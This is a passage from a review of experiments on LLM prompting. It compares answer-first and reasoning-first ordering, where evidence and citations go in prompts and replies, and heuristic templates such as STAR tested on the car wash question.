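Xie asked the same models the same questions under an answer-first and a reasoning-first prompt, a comparison missing from most of this literature. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, and all the questions were multiple choice.

| Question set | Correct answers, answer-first → reasoning-first | Order consistency |
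|---|---|---|
| MMLU (1,531 exam questions) | Claude 83.8% → 86.0%; Gemini 71.4% → 76.9%; Llama 76.4% → 82.1% | 79–88% |
| TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite a common misconception) | Claude 83.4% → 82.6%; Gemini 71.8% → 73.4%; Llama 69.0% → 65.6%; GPT 63.6% → 61.3% | 74–90% |
| LogiQA (1,000 logic questions) | Claude 72.5% → 72.4%; Gemini 60.4% → 62.2%; Llama 68.0% → 65.5%; GPT 62.7% → 61.2% | 66–87% |
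| BIG-bench "ruin names" (447 questions on which misspelt name is funny) | Claude 88.8% → 88.8%; Llama 82.3% → 85.9%; GPT 85.0% → 81.7% | 83–90% |

Claude, Gemini and Llama scored higher on MMLU when they reasoned first. On TruthfulQA, every model except Gemini scored higher when it answered first. Xie gives no error margins, but we can estimate them roughly from his figures, because only questions on which the two orders disagree affect the gap between their scores. The leads for reasoning first on MMLU are about three to six times their standard error. On TruthfulQA, only Llama's 3.4-point lead for answering first is more than twice its standard error. The advantage of reasoning first on MMLU is therefore well supported, while the evidence that answering first helps on TruthfulQA is only suggestive.

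Claude's replies to two questions suggest how each order can go wrong. Asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, Claude answered "no" under the answer-first prompt, then mentioned the Nigerian laureate Wole Soyinka and argued that his prize didn't count as the country's. When it reasoned first, it mentioned Soyinka before answering and said yes. The other question was when to watch out for vampires. Answering first, Claude replied that they aren't real. Reasoning first, it noted that they are fictional, but then discussed vampire lore at length and chose "at night". Xie picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common either kind of error is.

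Order consistency is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer in both orders, whether or not that answer is right. It captures many changes that don't show up in accuracy. Gemini changed its answer on 34% of the LogiQA questions, but its accuracy changed by less than 2 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since Xie reports no repeat runs of the same prompt.

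The same instability appears on questions with no right answer. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters gave survey-style opinions about affordable housing. The choices they made after explaining matched the ones they made when answering directly only 65% to 79% of the time. Moving the explanation could therefore be enough to change the results of a simulated survey.

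Xie proposes order consistency as an easy way to gauge a model's reliability, because it correlates with accuracy. He calls most of the correlations statistically significant, but each is calculated from only four models. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual 5% test, and only 6 of his 20 do. At least one of those six is also hard to reproduce. He reports a correlation of 0.999 with answer-first accuracy on TruthfulQA, but the scores in his tables give 0.84.

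Another slip is that the appendix appears to swap the labels of the two prompts. The text under "answer-first prompt" asks for the reasoning first, and the text under the other label asks for the answer first, although the replies match their labels. The mistake is probably only in the figures. If the experiment had also swapped the prompts, every difference in the table would have the opposite sign, and answering first would work better on MMLU.

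Xie's remedy is reflexive prompting, which shows the model both of its replies and asks for a final decision, for a total of three calls per question. Its accuracy averaged 77.2% over the 16 combinations of model and question set. A majority vote among three ordinary prompts averaged 77.0%, so nearly all of the benefit seems to come from asking three times.

### The case for putting the conclusion first

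The strongest claim for answering first comes from Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*. They took their template from legal and military writing, which puts the conclusion before its defence. The model first states its answer under the heading "ANSWER PREVIEW", then lists two or three facts from the document, analyses them, and writes a conclusion.

Qian and colleagues tested four models of 12 to 14 billion parameters on 1,618 yes-or-no questions. The questions covered sentiment in financial news, unfair terms in consumer contracts, the legal rule on hearsay, and medical research abstracts (PubMedQA). Their template averaged 83.9%, compared with 80.9% for direct answers and 78.6% for chain-of-thought prompting.

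| Prompt | Financial news | Consumer contracts | Hearsay | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 94.3% | 93.9% | 49.5% | 86.1% | 80.9% |
| Chain of thought | 92.7% | 91.5% | 49.7% | 80.5% | 78.6% |
| Full template | 95.5% | 96.1% | 54.5% | 89.5% | 83.9% |
| Without the instructions to put the answer first and last | 94.5% | 92.3% | 41.3% | 86.9% | 78.8% |
| Without the separate conclusion | 70.9% | 68.9% | 49.3% | 56.7% | 61.4% |
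| Without either of these or the clear statement of the answer | 35.1% | 67.5% | 53.8% | 47.8% | 51.0% |

But the winning template asks for the answer twice, at the start and at the end. Its last line has to read "My answer is:" followed by yes or no, and it comes after the facts and the analysis. If the scoring program used that last line, the model was giving a draft answer, then reasoning, then giving a final answer. Qian and colleagues don't say which answer they scored when the two differed.

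Their ablations, in which they removed parts of the template, suggest that the ending matters more than the opening, although they conclude that the conclusion-first structure is the main source of the accuracy. Removing the separate conclusion at the end lowered the score by 22.5 points, while removing the instructions to put the answer first and last lowered it by 5.1. Most of that smaller drop came from the hearsay questions. There are only 94 of these, and every method scored close to chance on them.

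The 35.1% on financial news is stranger. Guessing would give about 50% on a two-way question, and the same models scored 94.3% there when they gave only the answer. It is more likely that the program couldn't find an answer in many replies and marked them wrong than that the models persistently chose the rarer label. If the models classified sentences as well as usual, the program would have found an answer in little more than a third of their replies.

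The program may also have failed to read some chain-of-thought replies, because the chain-of-thought prompt specified no final answer line. On PubMedQA, chain-of-thought prompting scored 5.6 points lower than direct answers, a gap that 6 or 7% unreadable replies would be enough to explain. Qian and colleagues don't report how many answers were unreadable. One of their models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was also trained on the output of a reasoning model, so it may have reasoned before replying regardless of the prompt.

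Even so, the direct answers did well. These models had little to gain from reasoning on yes-or-no questions about a supplied text, which agrees with what Sprague and colleagues found for reading comprehension. But the experiment doesn't show that putting the answer first makes a model more accurate. Testing that would require two templates with the same sections and only one answer each, placed at the start of one template and the end of the other.

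### A medical model that did worse after reasoning

In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It scored 47.6% when it answered directly and 41.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones.

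They attribute the loss to overthinking. In one example, the model identified colchicine as a treatment for acute gout, then weighed its side effects and chose allopurinol, which doctors shouldn't start during an attack. As in Claude's mistake about vampires, the model had the right idea but reasoned its way to a wrong answer.

The scoring method may be a more mundane explanation. Replies were cut off at 256 tokens, and the program took the first valid letter as the answer. In one of the printed examples, the chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to analyse each option. The reply starts with "A) Tuberculosis", explains why tuberculosis is unlikely, and reaches the limit while discussing option B, so the recorded answer is A. Two more of the printed failures, including the one about gout, were also recorded as A.

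Over the whole test, chain-of-thought prompting raised the share of A answers from 45.9% to 52.3%, although A was correct only 32.2% of the time. That shift is about as large as the drop in accuracy. Sadanandan and Behzadan reply that the program failed to read only 2.1% of the chain-of-thought answers, but that figure counts responses in which it found no letter and would not include any in which it found the wrong one.

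The paper's other results also weaken the case against reasoning. With three solved examples in the prompt, the ranking reversed, and chain-of-thought prompting scored 40.8% against 35.7% for direct answers. The best result, 51.8%, came from taking whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability, without letting it write anything. Some of the errors therefore evidently came from writing or reading the answer, not from the model's medical knowledge. Reasoning may well hurt a small model on recall questions, but showing this would require a rerun with more space and a fixed final answer line.

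### When each order wins

Reasoning first is more accurate than answering first when the answer depends on intermediate results that the model has to calculate, and when the model can write sound steps. In tests by Wei and colleagues in 2022, only models with about 100 billion parameters gained from reasoning, while smaller ones wrote fluent but nonsensical steps and did worse. That threshold seems to have dropped a long way since, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 depends heavily on its reasoning in arithmetic. Reasoning helps less on problems that take a single step, and on the easiest arithmetic set in the 2022 tests it changed accuracy very little or lowered it.

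The reasoning doesn't have to be long. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. After the answer had changed for the last time, the models wrote another 760 tokens on average. Simple rules for stopping early saved 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2%. This supports shortening the reasoning but not answering before it, because the models still need some reasoning before their answers stop changing.

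Answering first is about as accurate as reasoning first when the model can recognise the answer without deriving it, as it can for many questions about common misconceptions, general knowledge or a short supplied text. The best-supported advantage for answering first is Llama's 3.4-point lead on TruthfulQA, but small advantages for reasoning first are just as common. On exams that mix recall with calculation, such as MMLU, the benefit of reasoning first is roughly proportional to the share of calculation.

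A prompt can impose the losing order by accident, as happened to the STAR procedure in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*.

Answering first can lower accuracy by more than 60 points on problems that need calculation. Reasoning first on questions that don't need it has rarely lowered accuracy by more than 5 or 6 points, and the largest of those drops may be scoring errors. For a model that does no thinking before its reply, reasoning first is therefore the safer choice when the questions are mixed or not known in advance.

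## Does it help to put the evidence first?

Evidence can come first in the prompt or in the model's reply. In the prompt, placing a passage before the question made small autoregressive models about 14 percentage points more accurate on average in each of two experiments. Asking for citations in the reply makes some models more accurate and others less, and the cited text often fails to support everything the model asserts. Most experiments on citing compare replies with and without citations, so they can't show where in the reply the citations should go.

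### The passage before or after the question

Researchers used to put the passage before or after the question without testing which order worked better. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) tried both orders in *It Is Not About What You Say*, using nine models with up to 13 billion parameters and three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages. Accuracy averaged 49.9% with the passage first and 36.4% with the question first. The largest gain from putting the passage first was 31 points, for GPT-J on a set of real Google searches. In two cases the question-first prompt did better, by about 1 point.

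All nine models are now old, and the size of the gain is uncertain. The question-first prompt ended with the passage, and some of these models had been trained only to continue text, so they may have continued the passage instead of answering. The scoring program also missed many correct answers because it looked for the expected wording. It marked 58% of Llama 2's replies to the Google searches correct when the passage came first, but Shaier and colleagues read 100 of those replies and judged 82% correct. They checked only that order, and the program may have missed a different share of correct answers in the other.

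Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, largely avoided both problems by using multiple-choice questions and recording which of the four option letters the model gave the highest probability. They tested 21 autoregressive models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four reading tests. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came first, followed by the question and then the options. They averaged 54.5% when the passage came after the question and options, which was hardly better than with no passage.

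The cause they propose is the same one-way reading that stops an answer from drawing on an explanation written after it. A model computes an internal record of each token, called a hidden state, from that token and the ones before it. If the passage comes last, the hidden states of the options contain nothing about the passage. In the notation of information theory,

$$I(h_O; C \mid Q, O) = 0$$

which means that, given the question $Q$ and the options $O$, the options' hidden states $h_O$ carry no information about the passage $C$. The model can still read the whole prompt before it picks a letter, but it has to match four options to the passage in that one step. If the passage comes first, it can start matching as it reads each option.

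Ok and Lee tested this by interfering with the options in both orders.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.3% |
| The same, with the options blocked from reading the passage | 42.5% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5% |
| The same, with the options' hidden states copied in from the passage-first prompt | 60.5% |
| The same, with the options repeated after the passage | 62.8% |

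They also ruled out two other explanations, unfamiliarity with the passage-last order and failure to recall the options. Five solved examples, which should have helped if the order were merely unfamiliar, raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The models could also repeat the options at least as accurately with the passage last as with the passage first.

One-way reading probably explains much of the gap, though not all of it. When the options were repeated after the passage, the model could process them with all the information available in the better order, yet accuracy was still 6.5 points lower. With blocking, accuracy was 42.5%, which is 12 points below the ordinary passage-last score. The model processes the options without access to the passage in both cases, so the block must also harm it in some other way.

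The gap was 6 or 7 points on short passages and more than 20 on passages about three or four times as long, which supports Anthropic's advice to put long documents above the question. The gap halved when the models reasoned before answering, and shrank by 83% for a larger Gemini model. Prompt order therefore probably matters less for models that reason first.

### When two pieces of evidence disagree

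In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models two contradictory sources, one in ordinary text and the other a set of triples, which are facts in a form such as (Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City). They made one source false and put it either before or after the true one. The prompt warned that the sources might conflict.

No order was best for every model. When the triples were false, Qwen3-8B's F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing answers, was 19.7 points higher with the true text first, while DeepSeek-V3.2's was 7.7 points lower. GPT-4o scored 4.1 points higher with that order, and GPT-5.1 scored 4.8 points lower.

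The effects were generally smaller for the three reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3.2 gives the fairest comparison, because it was tested both with and without thinking. Thinking reduced its order effect from 7.7 to 4.2 points when the triples were false, and from 3.3 to 1.5 points when the text was false. The scores of o3-mini, another reasoning model, changed by less than 1 point.

The order mattered much less than the false evidence itself. With false triples, GPT-5.1's score fell from 90.2% to 46.7%, averaged over both orders. Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by having models list every candidate answer and explain the case for each before choosing. Setting out the evidence this way doesn't help much if the model then relies on the wrong piece of it. On questions that either source could answer alone, the method raised GPT-4o's share of exactly correct replies by 10.5 points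 when the triples were false. When the text was false, it lowered GPT-4o's share by 4.7 points and Qwen3-8B's by 31.

### The same text under different labels

Prompts often mark supplied text with a label such as "Evidence:" or "Reference:". Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) tested the effect of these labels in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*. They took 500 multiple-choice exam questions, picked a wrong option for each, and added a statement that this option was the answer. They varied only the label in front of the statement. Without the statement, GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly.

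| Label on the false statement | GPT-5.5 replies that adopted it |
|---|---|
| Instruction: | 95.6% |
| Reference: | 80.2% |
| No label | 72.4% |
| Evidence: | 71.6% |
| Example: | 11.4% |

Labeling the statement as evidence made no visible difference, but labeling it as an example made GPT-5.5 disregard it most of the time. Three other models also adopted the statement least often under the label "Example:", at rates from 5% to 32%. The label's meaning can't explain every result, however, because Llama-3-8B adopted the statement most often, 88.4% of the time, under the made-up word "Zorple:".

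The effect also depends on the task. On arithmetic word problems, which require calculation, models adopted almost none of the supplied statements. Since every statement was false, the experiment measures how readily models accept what they are given, not how well they use good evidence. Still, two prompts that both put the evidence first could produce quite different results just because the evidence is labeled a reference in one and an example in the other.

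### How a quote-first template works

Let $D$ be a document, $q$ a question, $e$ a quotation and $a$ the answer. A quote-first template makes the model draw a quotation from $p(e \mid D, q)$ and then an answer from $p(a \mid D, q, e)$. With the ferry timetable from the beginning, this goes as follows:

1. The model selects the sentences that bear on the question. For a passenger travelling on a public holiday, these are the sentence about holidays and the one about weekends.
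2. It copies them out. They now stand directly before the place where the answer will go, with the sentences about weekday ferries and bicycles left behind.
3. It writes the answer. The whole document is still in the prompt, so the model can use sentences it didn't quote.

A program can check a quotation by searching the document for it, but it can't check free-form reasoning this way. However, a quotation adds no inference to the text, so quoting first should probably help more when the relevant sentence is hard to find than when the difficulty is in combining sentences.

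When the model quotes first, a wrong quotation can lead it to a wrong answer, just as a bad rationale can. Quoting after the answer avoids this, but the model then samples the quotation from $p(e \mid D, q, a)$, so it looks for text to support an answer it has already written.

### Does citing make the answer more accurate?

Banerjee and colleagues compared four prompts on long texts, asking for the answer only, brief reasoning, citations, or both reasoning and citations. In the two prompts that ask for citations, the JSON example puts the line numbers before the answer, although the instruction above it mentions the answer first. The combined prompt also puts up to three sentences of reasoning before the line numbers. No prompt has an example with the line numbers after the answer, so the experiment tests the effect of asking for citations but not the effect of their position.

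The texts ran from 10,000 to a million characters. The harder questions took two steps, like the one about the vegan who can't eat brandade. On these, adding citations to the answer-only prompt raised accuracy by about 15 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 14 for Gemini 3 Flash, but lowered it by about 5 points for GPT-5 and 22 for GPT-4o. These figures are averages of the reported scores over all the text lengths each model could handle. Each reported score comes from only 16 trials, so small differences mean little.

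Another problem is that the prompts differ in how much they let the model infer. These questions rely on a fact that the text leaves out. The answer-only prompt allows "strong, logical inferences", while the citing prompt tells the model to use only the text, and to reply "NA" if the text doesn't contain the answer. A model that follows the citing prompt literally will reply "NA" and lose the mark, so some of the losses blamed on citing may come from this instruction instead.

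Brief reasoning without citations beat citing alone by an average of 8.5 points on one-step questions and 27.2 on two-step ones. Reasoning with citations beat citing alone by 2.2 and 12.3 points. On two-step questions, scores were therefore about 15 points lower with the citation requirement, even when the model reasoned first. But the reasoning prompt also told models that they might need to infer the answer, and the version without citations dropped the "NA" option and the JSON format, so Banerjee and colleagues treat this as a comparison of whole prompts.

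Their test on news articles is better controlled, because the articles contained all the facts needed and the answer-only and citing prompts differed by a single sentence. The last column counts replies with the right answer and every required line.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, with citations | Right answer and all required lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 82% | 86% | 28% |
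| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 68% | 82% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 80% | 78% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 88% | 88.5% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 75% | 54% | 2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 200 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 5.5% |

Sonnet's gain is seven questions out of 50. The losses of GPT-OSS and Nemotron are far too large to be chance, and suggest that weaker models struggle to find the answer and keep track of line numbers at the same time.

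Accuracy and support don't rise together. Sonnet gained the most accuracy from citing, but almost none of its correct answers cited all the lines needed to support them. The joint score in the last column is strict, but strict marking alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 74 points.

Putting the evidence first had mixed results in a small fact-checking study. *Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (Serafeimidi, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, tested eight prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini reached its best accuracy on 350 political claims, 69.4%, with a prompt that made it work out how the evidence related to a claim before judging it. On 150 claims that required several sources, Llama scored 50% with a prompt that made it extract supporting and refuting evidence first, and 63% with a prompt containing solved examples.

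Another model rated how faithful each explanation was to the source, on a scale from 1 to 5. The plainest prompt, which asks for a verdict and then an explanation, scored highest in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, though most of the differences were tiny.

Those ratings may be a poor measure of whether the evidence supports the verdict, because they stay high even when the verdict is wrong. When Serafeimidi told the models in advance that every political claim was false, they wrongly agreed on more than half of the claims under some prompts, but their explanations still scored about 4.3 to 4.5.

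### Citing before, during or after the writing

Most systems that cite their sources don't quote first. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with drafting an answer and adding the citations afterwards. They found a trade-off between how much of the answer gets a citation and how often the citations are correct. Under both methods, citation quality depended mainly on the search that found the documents.

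Citing while writing takes one pass, but according to *C$^2$-Cite* (2026), it relies on the model to follow the citation format precisely. Tracing sources afterwards requires a second stage, but it works with models that have not been trained to cite.

The system in *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) selects parts of the sources first and then writes the text from them, so each sentence comes with its source. Its citations were far shorter than those of earlier methods, and people checked them in almost half the time, which is a good reason to use the method. But the accuracy of the citations barely changed, so the results don't show that the method makes the model right more often.

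One experiment did move the quoted evidence within the reply, though not past the answer. A different Banerjee led it. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, asked for a label, then short quotations from the input, then an explanation. The inputs were in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali, and the explanation was either in the same language or in English. As a check, they swapped the quotations and the explanation and measured the overlap between the words quoted under each order with the Jaccard index:

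$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This measure divides the number of words that both selections share by the number that appear in either. The appendix gives a mean of 0.87, the score for two 14-word selections with 13 words in common. But the main text gives 0.78, the score for two eight-word selections with seven in common. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the check covered one model or two.

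On either figure, the order of quotation and explanation made little difference to what the model quoted. But in both orders the model wrote its label first and then chose quotations to support it, so the comparison didn't test whether quoting before the answer makes a difference.

### Scoring support claim by claim

One overall rating can hide an unsupported sentence among several good ones, so more careful studies score each claim separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, did this for 14 models answering 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines. The models had to follow every claim with a word-for-word quotation. The scoring had four stages:

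1. A program removes the citations and splits the answer into sentences. A language model keeps the sentences that make a checkable claim.
2. The program checks that each claim has a citation.
3. It searches the cited section of the guideline for the quotation, allowing for differences in formatting and for words left out with an ellipsis.
4. A second language model sees only the question, the claim and its quotations. It decides whether the quotations support the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradict it.

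The final score is the share of all claims that pass every stage, and only full support counts as a pass. Zhang and colleagues then searched the sections each model had read for better quotations, to see how many of the remaining claims the guidelines could have supported.

| Model | Claims with a word-for-word quotation | Fully supported by the quotations given | Fully supported after the extra search |
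|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 copied every quotation accurately, and nearly all of its quotations supported at least part of the claim. But they fully supported little more than a third of its claims. The extra search raised that share to 85%, so most of what the model said was in the guidelines, but it had quoted too little of them. Nearly a third of Haiku's quotations, however, failed the word-for-word check.

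The extra search is a way of citing afterwards, and it more than doubled Opus's score. This supports repairing citations after drafting, although a second attempt at choosing quotations would probably help under any template.

These scores depend on what the judge is told to count as support. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) instructs the judge to assess what the claim asserts, including any limits it states. If a report says that a method doesn't generalise, a result in which the method fails supports the claim. In *SPIRE*'s (2026) test, readers should be able to recover the supported part of the answer from the selected passages alone. A passage that only hints at the answer fails this test, and so does one chosen because the model could already answer without it.

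### Why an accurate quotation may not support the conclusion

An exact quotation may not fully support the answer. Suppose a model tells the ferry passenger that the last boat on the holiday leaves at 17:15, and quotes "Public holidays follow the Sunday timetable." The quotation is exact and relevant, but it doesn't include the time, so the passenger would also need the sentence that gives the Sunday departure. This is partial support, Claude Opus 5's most common failing in the clinical test.

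Models may be especially likely to leave out a fact they already know. In one version of the brandade test, Banerjee and colleagues included both the character's diet and the ingredients of the dish in the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the line about the diet 65% of the time and the one about the ingredients only 21% of the time, perhaps because it didn't need to look up what brandade is made of. Prior knowledge can't fully explain which facts models cite, though, because o3-mini cited the ingredients more often than the diet.

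A quotation can also support a conclusion that the rest of the document overturns. Suppose a timetable says "The last ferry to the island leaves at 18:40 from Monday to Friday" and gives an exception for public holidays two sentences later. A judge that sees only this quotation and the claim that Monday's last ferry leaves at 18:40 would probably accept the claim, because neither mentions holidays. The judge would need the source to check for exceptions.

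The source may also be wrong, as half the evidence was in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. A model can quote a false sentence accurately and draw the conclusion it supports. Even when a quotation is true and fully supports the answer, the model may not have used it to produce that answer. Whether it did is a question of process faithfulness.

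## What do heuristic templates add?

On broad benchmarks, a heuristic template usually adds a few points of accuracy over a plain prompt, and which procedure the template names makes little difference. The gain can be far larger when a step makes the model write down one decisive fact it would otherwise miss. Nearly all of this evidence concerns reasoning rather than quotations.

### Common procedures and their wording

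A procedure specifies which considerations the model should write down and in what order. A useful procedure makes the model more likely to write the step the answer depends on, provided the answer comes after that step.

The wordings in the table come from experiments. *Improving Language Models with Intentional Analysis* (Yin and Carenini, 2025) tested the plan-then-solve instruction. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested the role and STAR, a method people normally use to prepare for job interviews. The rule of thumb is from a set that *AdaReasoner* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combined with other settings.

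| Procedure | Wording | What the model should write |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-solve | "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem." | A plan, then the working |
| STAR | For the task step: "What needs to be accomplished?" | Situation, task, action, result |
| Legal outline | Identify the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts, conclude. | The same four parts |
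| Role | "You are an expert advisor helping people make practical decisions." | Nothing specific |
| Rule of thumb | "Apply creative reasoning to unearth unconventional insights and challenge standard assumptions" | Nothing specific |

A question from a Japanese legal test, used in *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), shows how the legal outline works. The issue is whether a guardian can cancel a purchase of daily necessities that an adult under guardianship made without the guardian's consent. The rule is that such a person's legal acts are voidable, except for purchases of daily necessities. The purchase falls under the exception, so the conclusion is that the guardian cannot cancel it. A model that stops at the general rule gets this wrong, and the rule step gives it a chance to write down the exception before it answers.

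### The car wash question

Should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away? They should drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model a 50-metre version of this question ten times. Five models were right every time, and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% chose to drive.

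Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the 100-metre version 20 times under each of six system prompts (standing instructions a developer places before the conversation).

| System prompt | Correct replies out of 20 | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.6 seconds |
| Role | 0 | 7.6 seconds |
| Role and STAR | 17 | 7.9 seconds |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 | 8.8 seconds |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 | 9.1 seconds |
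| All of these and simulated background documents | 20 | 8.3 seconds |

The facts about the user included that a Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, yet they helped much less than STAR did. Jo credits the user facts with 10 points on top of STAR and the background documents with 5 more, but these gains amount to two replies and one reply respectively, and could easily be chance.

Longer responses probably don't explain the jump from 0 to 17. Response time is a rough guide to how much a model writes, and Claude took almost as long with the role alone as with the role and STAR together.

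The content of the task step is a better candidate. Claude wrote the task about the car in all 17 correct replies, as in "Get your car to the car wash," and about the person in the three wrong ones. This fits Jo's account that writing down the goal brings out the unstated requirement. But it is only a correlation, since whatever led Claude to say "drive" may also have led it to mention the car. Jo could test this by supplying the task line, making it about the car in half the trials and about the person in the other half.

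Putting the answer later might also have helped. STAR puts the recommendation near the end, while replies to the role-only prompt may have opened with it. The study doesn't compare placing the same four steps before the answer with placing them after it.

### The same steps in a longer prompt

Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the original ten-line prompt, Claude answered correctly in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a repeat. Jo then put STAR inside the 60-line prompt of InterviewMate, a program that coaches people through job interviews. Claude got 0 of 20 right with one candidate's profile filled in, and 6 of 20 with another's.

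Jo's explanation is that the long prompt made Claude state its conclusion before it went through the steps. The main evidence is a reply that began "Short answer: Walk." Claude then went through the STAR steps, noted that "You have to drive the car there", and finished with "Bottom line: Drive your car to the wash." The reply gave the wrong answer first and reached the right one through the reasoning that followed, so whether it counts as wrong depends on which answer one scores.

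The quoted reply shows that the proposed mechanism can occur, but not that it caused the fall. It came from a separate manual test with a third profile and a distance of 50 metres, so it isn't one of the 40 scored replies. Jo also checked whether each scored reply mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. None of the 20 replies with the first profile did. If the answer had simply come too early, at least a few of them would probably have mentioned this afterwards, as the quoted reply did. That doesn't rule the explanation out, because an early "walk" might have steered the later reasoning towards defending it. With the second profile, seven replies mentioned the requirement and two of those recommended driving, so at most five of the 40 resemble the quoted reply.

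The wording of the long prompt is also weak evidence that it tells the model to answer first. Jo blames two phrases, "Lead with specifics" and "Point first". The second does not appear in the prompt printed in the paper. The first is followed by "not generalities", which makes it sound more like a request for concrete detail than for an early conclusion.

Several other differences could have lowered the long prompt's scores. It casts Claude as a job candidate, supplies a work history, and sets a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, which leaves little room for four steps. Content unrelated to order clearly matters, because the two profiles produced different scores under the same style instructions. The task step was slightly more helpful in the long prompt, where it also included "the goal or constraint", but Claude still missed the constraint.

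All the trials used the same question, and Jo's temperature setting switched off Claude's extended thinking, its private reasoning before a reply. The drop from 100% to 15% across the two profiles is far too large to be chance, but it was measured with only one production prompt, and its cause is still unknown.

To isolate the effect of order, one would add a sentence to each prompt asking for the recommendation either before or after the four steps. Both prompts would need the same role, profile and reply length, and neither could have a word limit.

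| Prompt | Steps, then recommendation | Recommendation, then steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lines | Accuracy should be high on either explanation. | Accuracy should collapse if order is the cause. |
| Production prompt, same role and profile as above | Accuracy should recover if order is the cause, and stay low if the other instructions are. | Accuracy should be low on either explanation. |

Jo proposes two other experiments, one with prompts of 20 to 50 lines and one that moves the STAR block within the prompt. These would measure the effects of prompt length and input order but wouldn't control where the answer goes in the reply.

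### One instruction among many

Jo calls the broader effect "instruction dilution". An instruction has less influence as more are added to the prompt. Earlier studies reviewed in the follow-up give some reason to expect this. Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) gave 20 leading models up to 500 instructions to include particular keywords. With 500 instructions, the best model reached only 68% accuracy. The models also favoured earlier instructions. When Di Maio and Gozzi (2025) combined six language tasks in one prompt, performance fell by 3.7% for Qwen3 4B and by 38.8% for Gemma 3 4B.

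These results make dilution plausible, but they don't show that it happened here. InterviewMate's prompt has a few dozen instructions, far fewer than 500, and neither study tested a reasoning procedure. Dilution and answer order could also work together, for example if a crowded prompt makes the model skip the steps and go straight to a recommendation. Either way, it makes sense to test a procedure inside the full prompt that will surround it.

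### Reasoning about the constraint, or favouring one answer

In both of Jo's studies, "drive" was always correct, so a prompt that made Claude recommend driving for every errand would also have scored 100%. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, addressed this by pairing questions. One version has an unstated constraint, such as a couch being too heavy to carry, and the other removes it with a small edit, such as changing the couch to a lamp.

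They measured selectivity:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Selectivity is $p_A - p_R$, where $p_A$ is how often the model picks the option the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ is how often it picks that option when the constraint is absent. A model that always picks that option scores zero. GPT-5.4 picked it 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 31% of the time when it was absent, for a selectivity of 0.61, compared with 0.87 for human raters.

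Li and colleagues then tried three procedures on four models: thinking step by step, listing the conditions that the goal requires, and breaking the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations gave a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that case, breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

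The required format makes this evidence against heuristic templates less conclusive than it looks. The procedures called for listing "before answering", but the format required "Answer: A or B" on the first line, and at least 99.3% of replies complied, so any visible list came after the answer. Only a model with a separate reasoning trace could have followed the steps before answering. R1 has one, but so does GPT-OSS-120B, whose selectivity fell by 0.06 under the same instruction.

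Li and colleagues let models answer freely on an earlier set of questions. Listing conditions raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts, from 72% to 82% with the constraint present and from 59% to 71% with it removed. Llama 4 Scout improved when the constraint was absent but got worse when it was present. Li and colleagues warn that the two question sets differ in construction and scoring. The position of the answer also differs, and rerunning the paired questions with the choice on the last line would show how much it matters.

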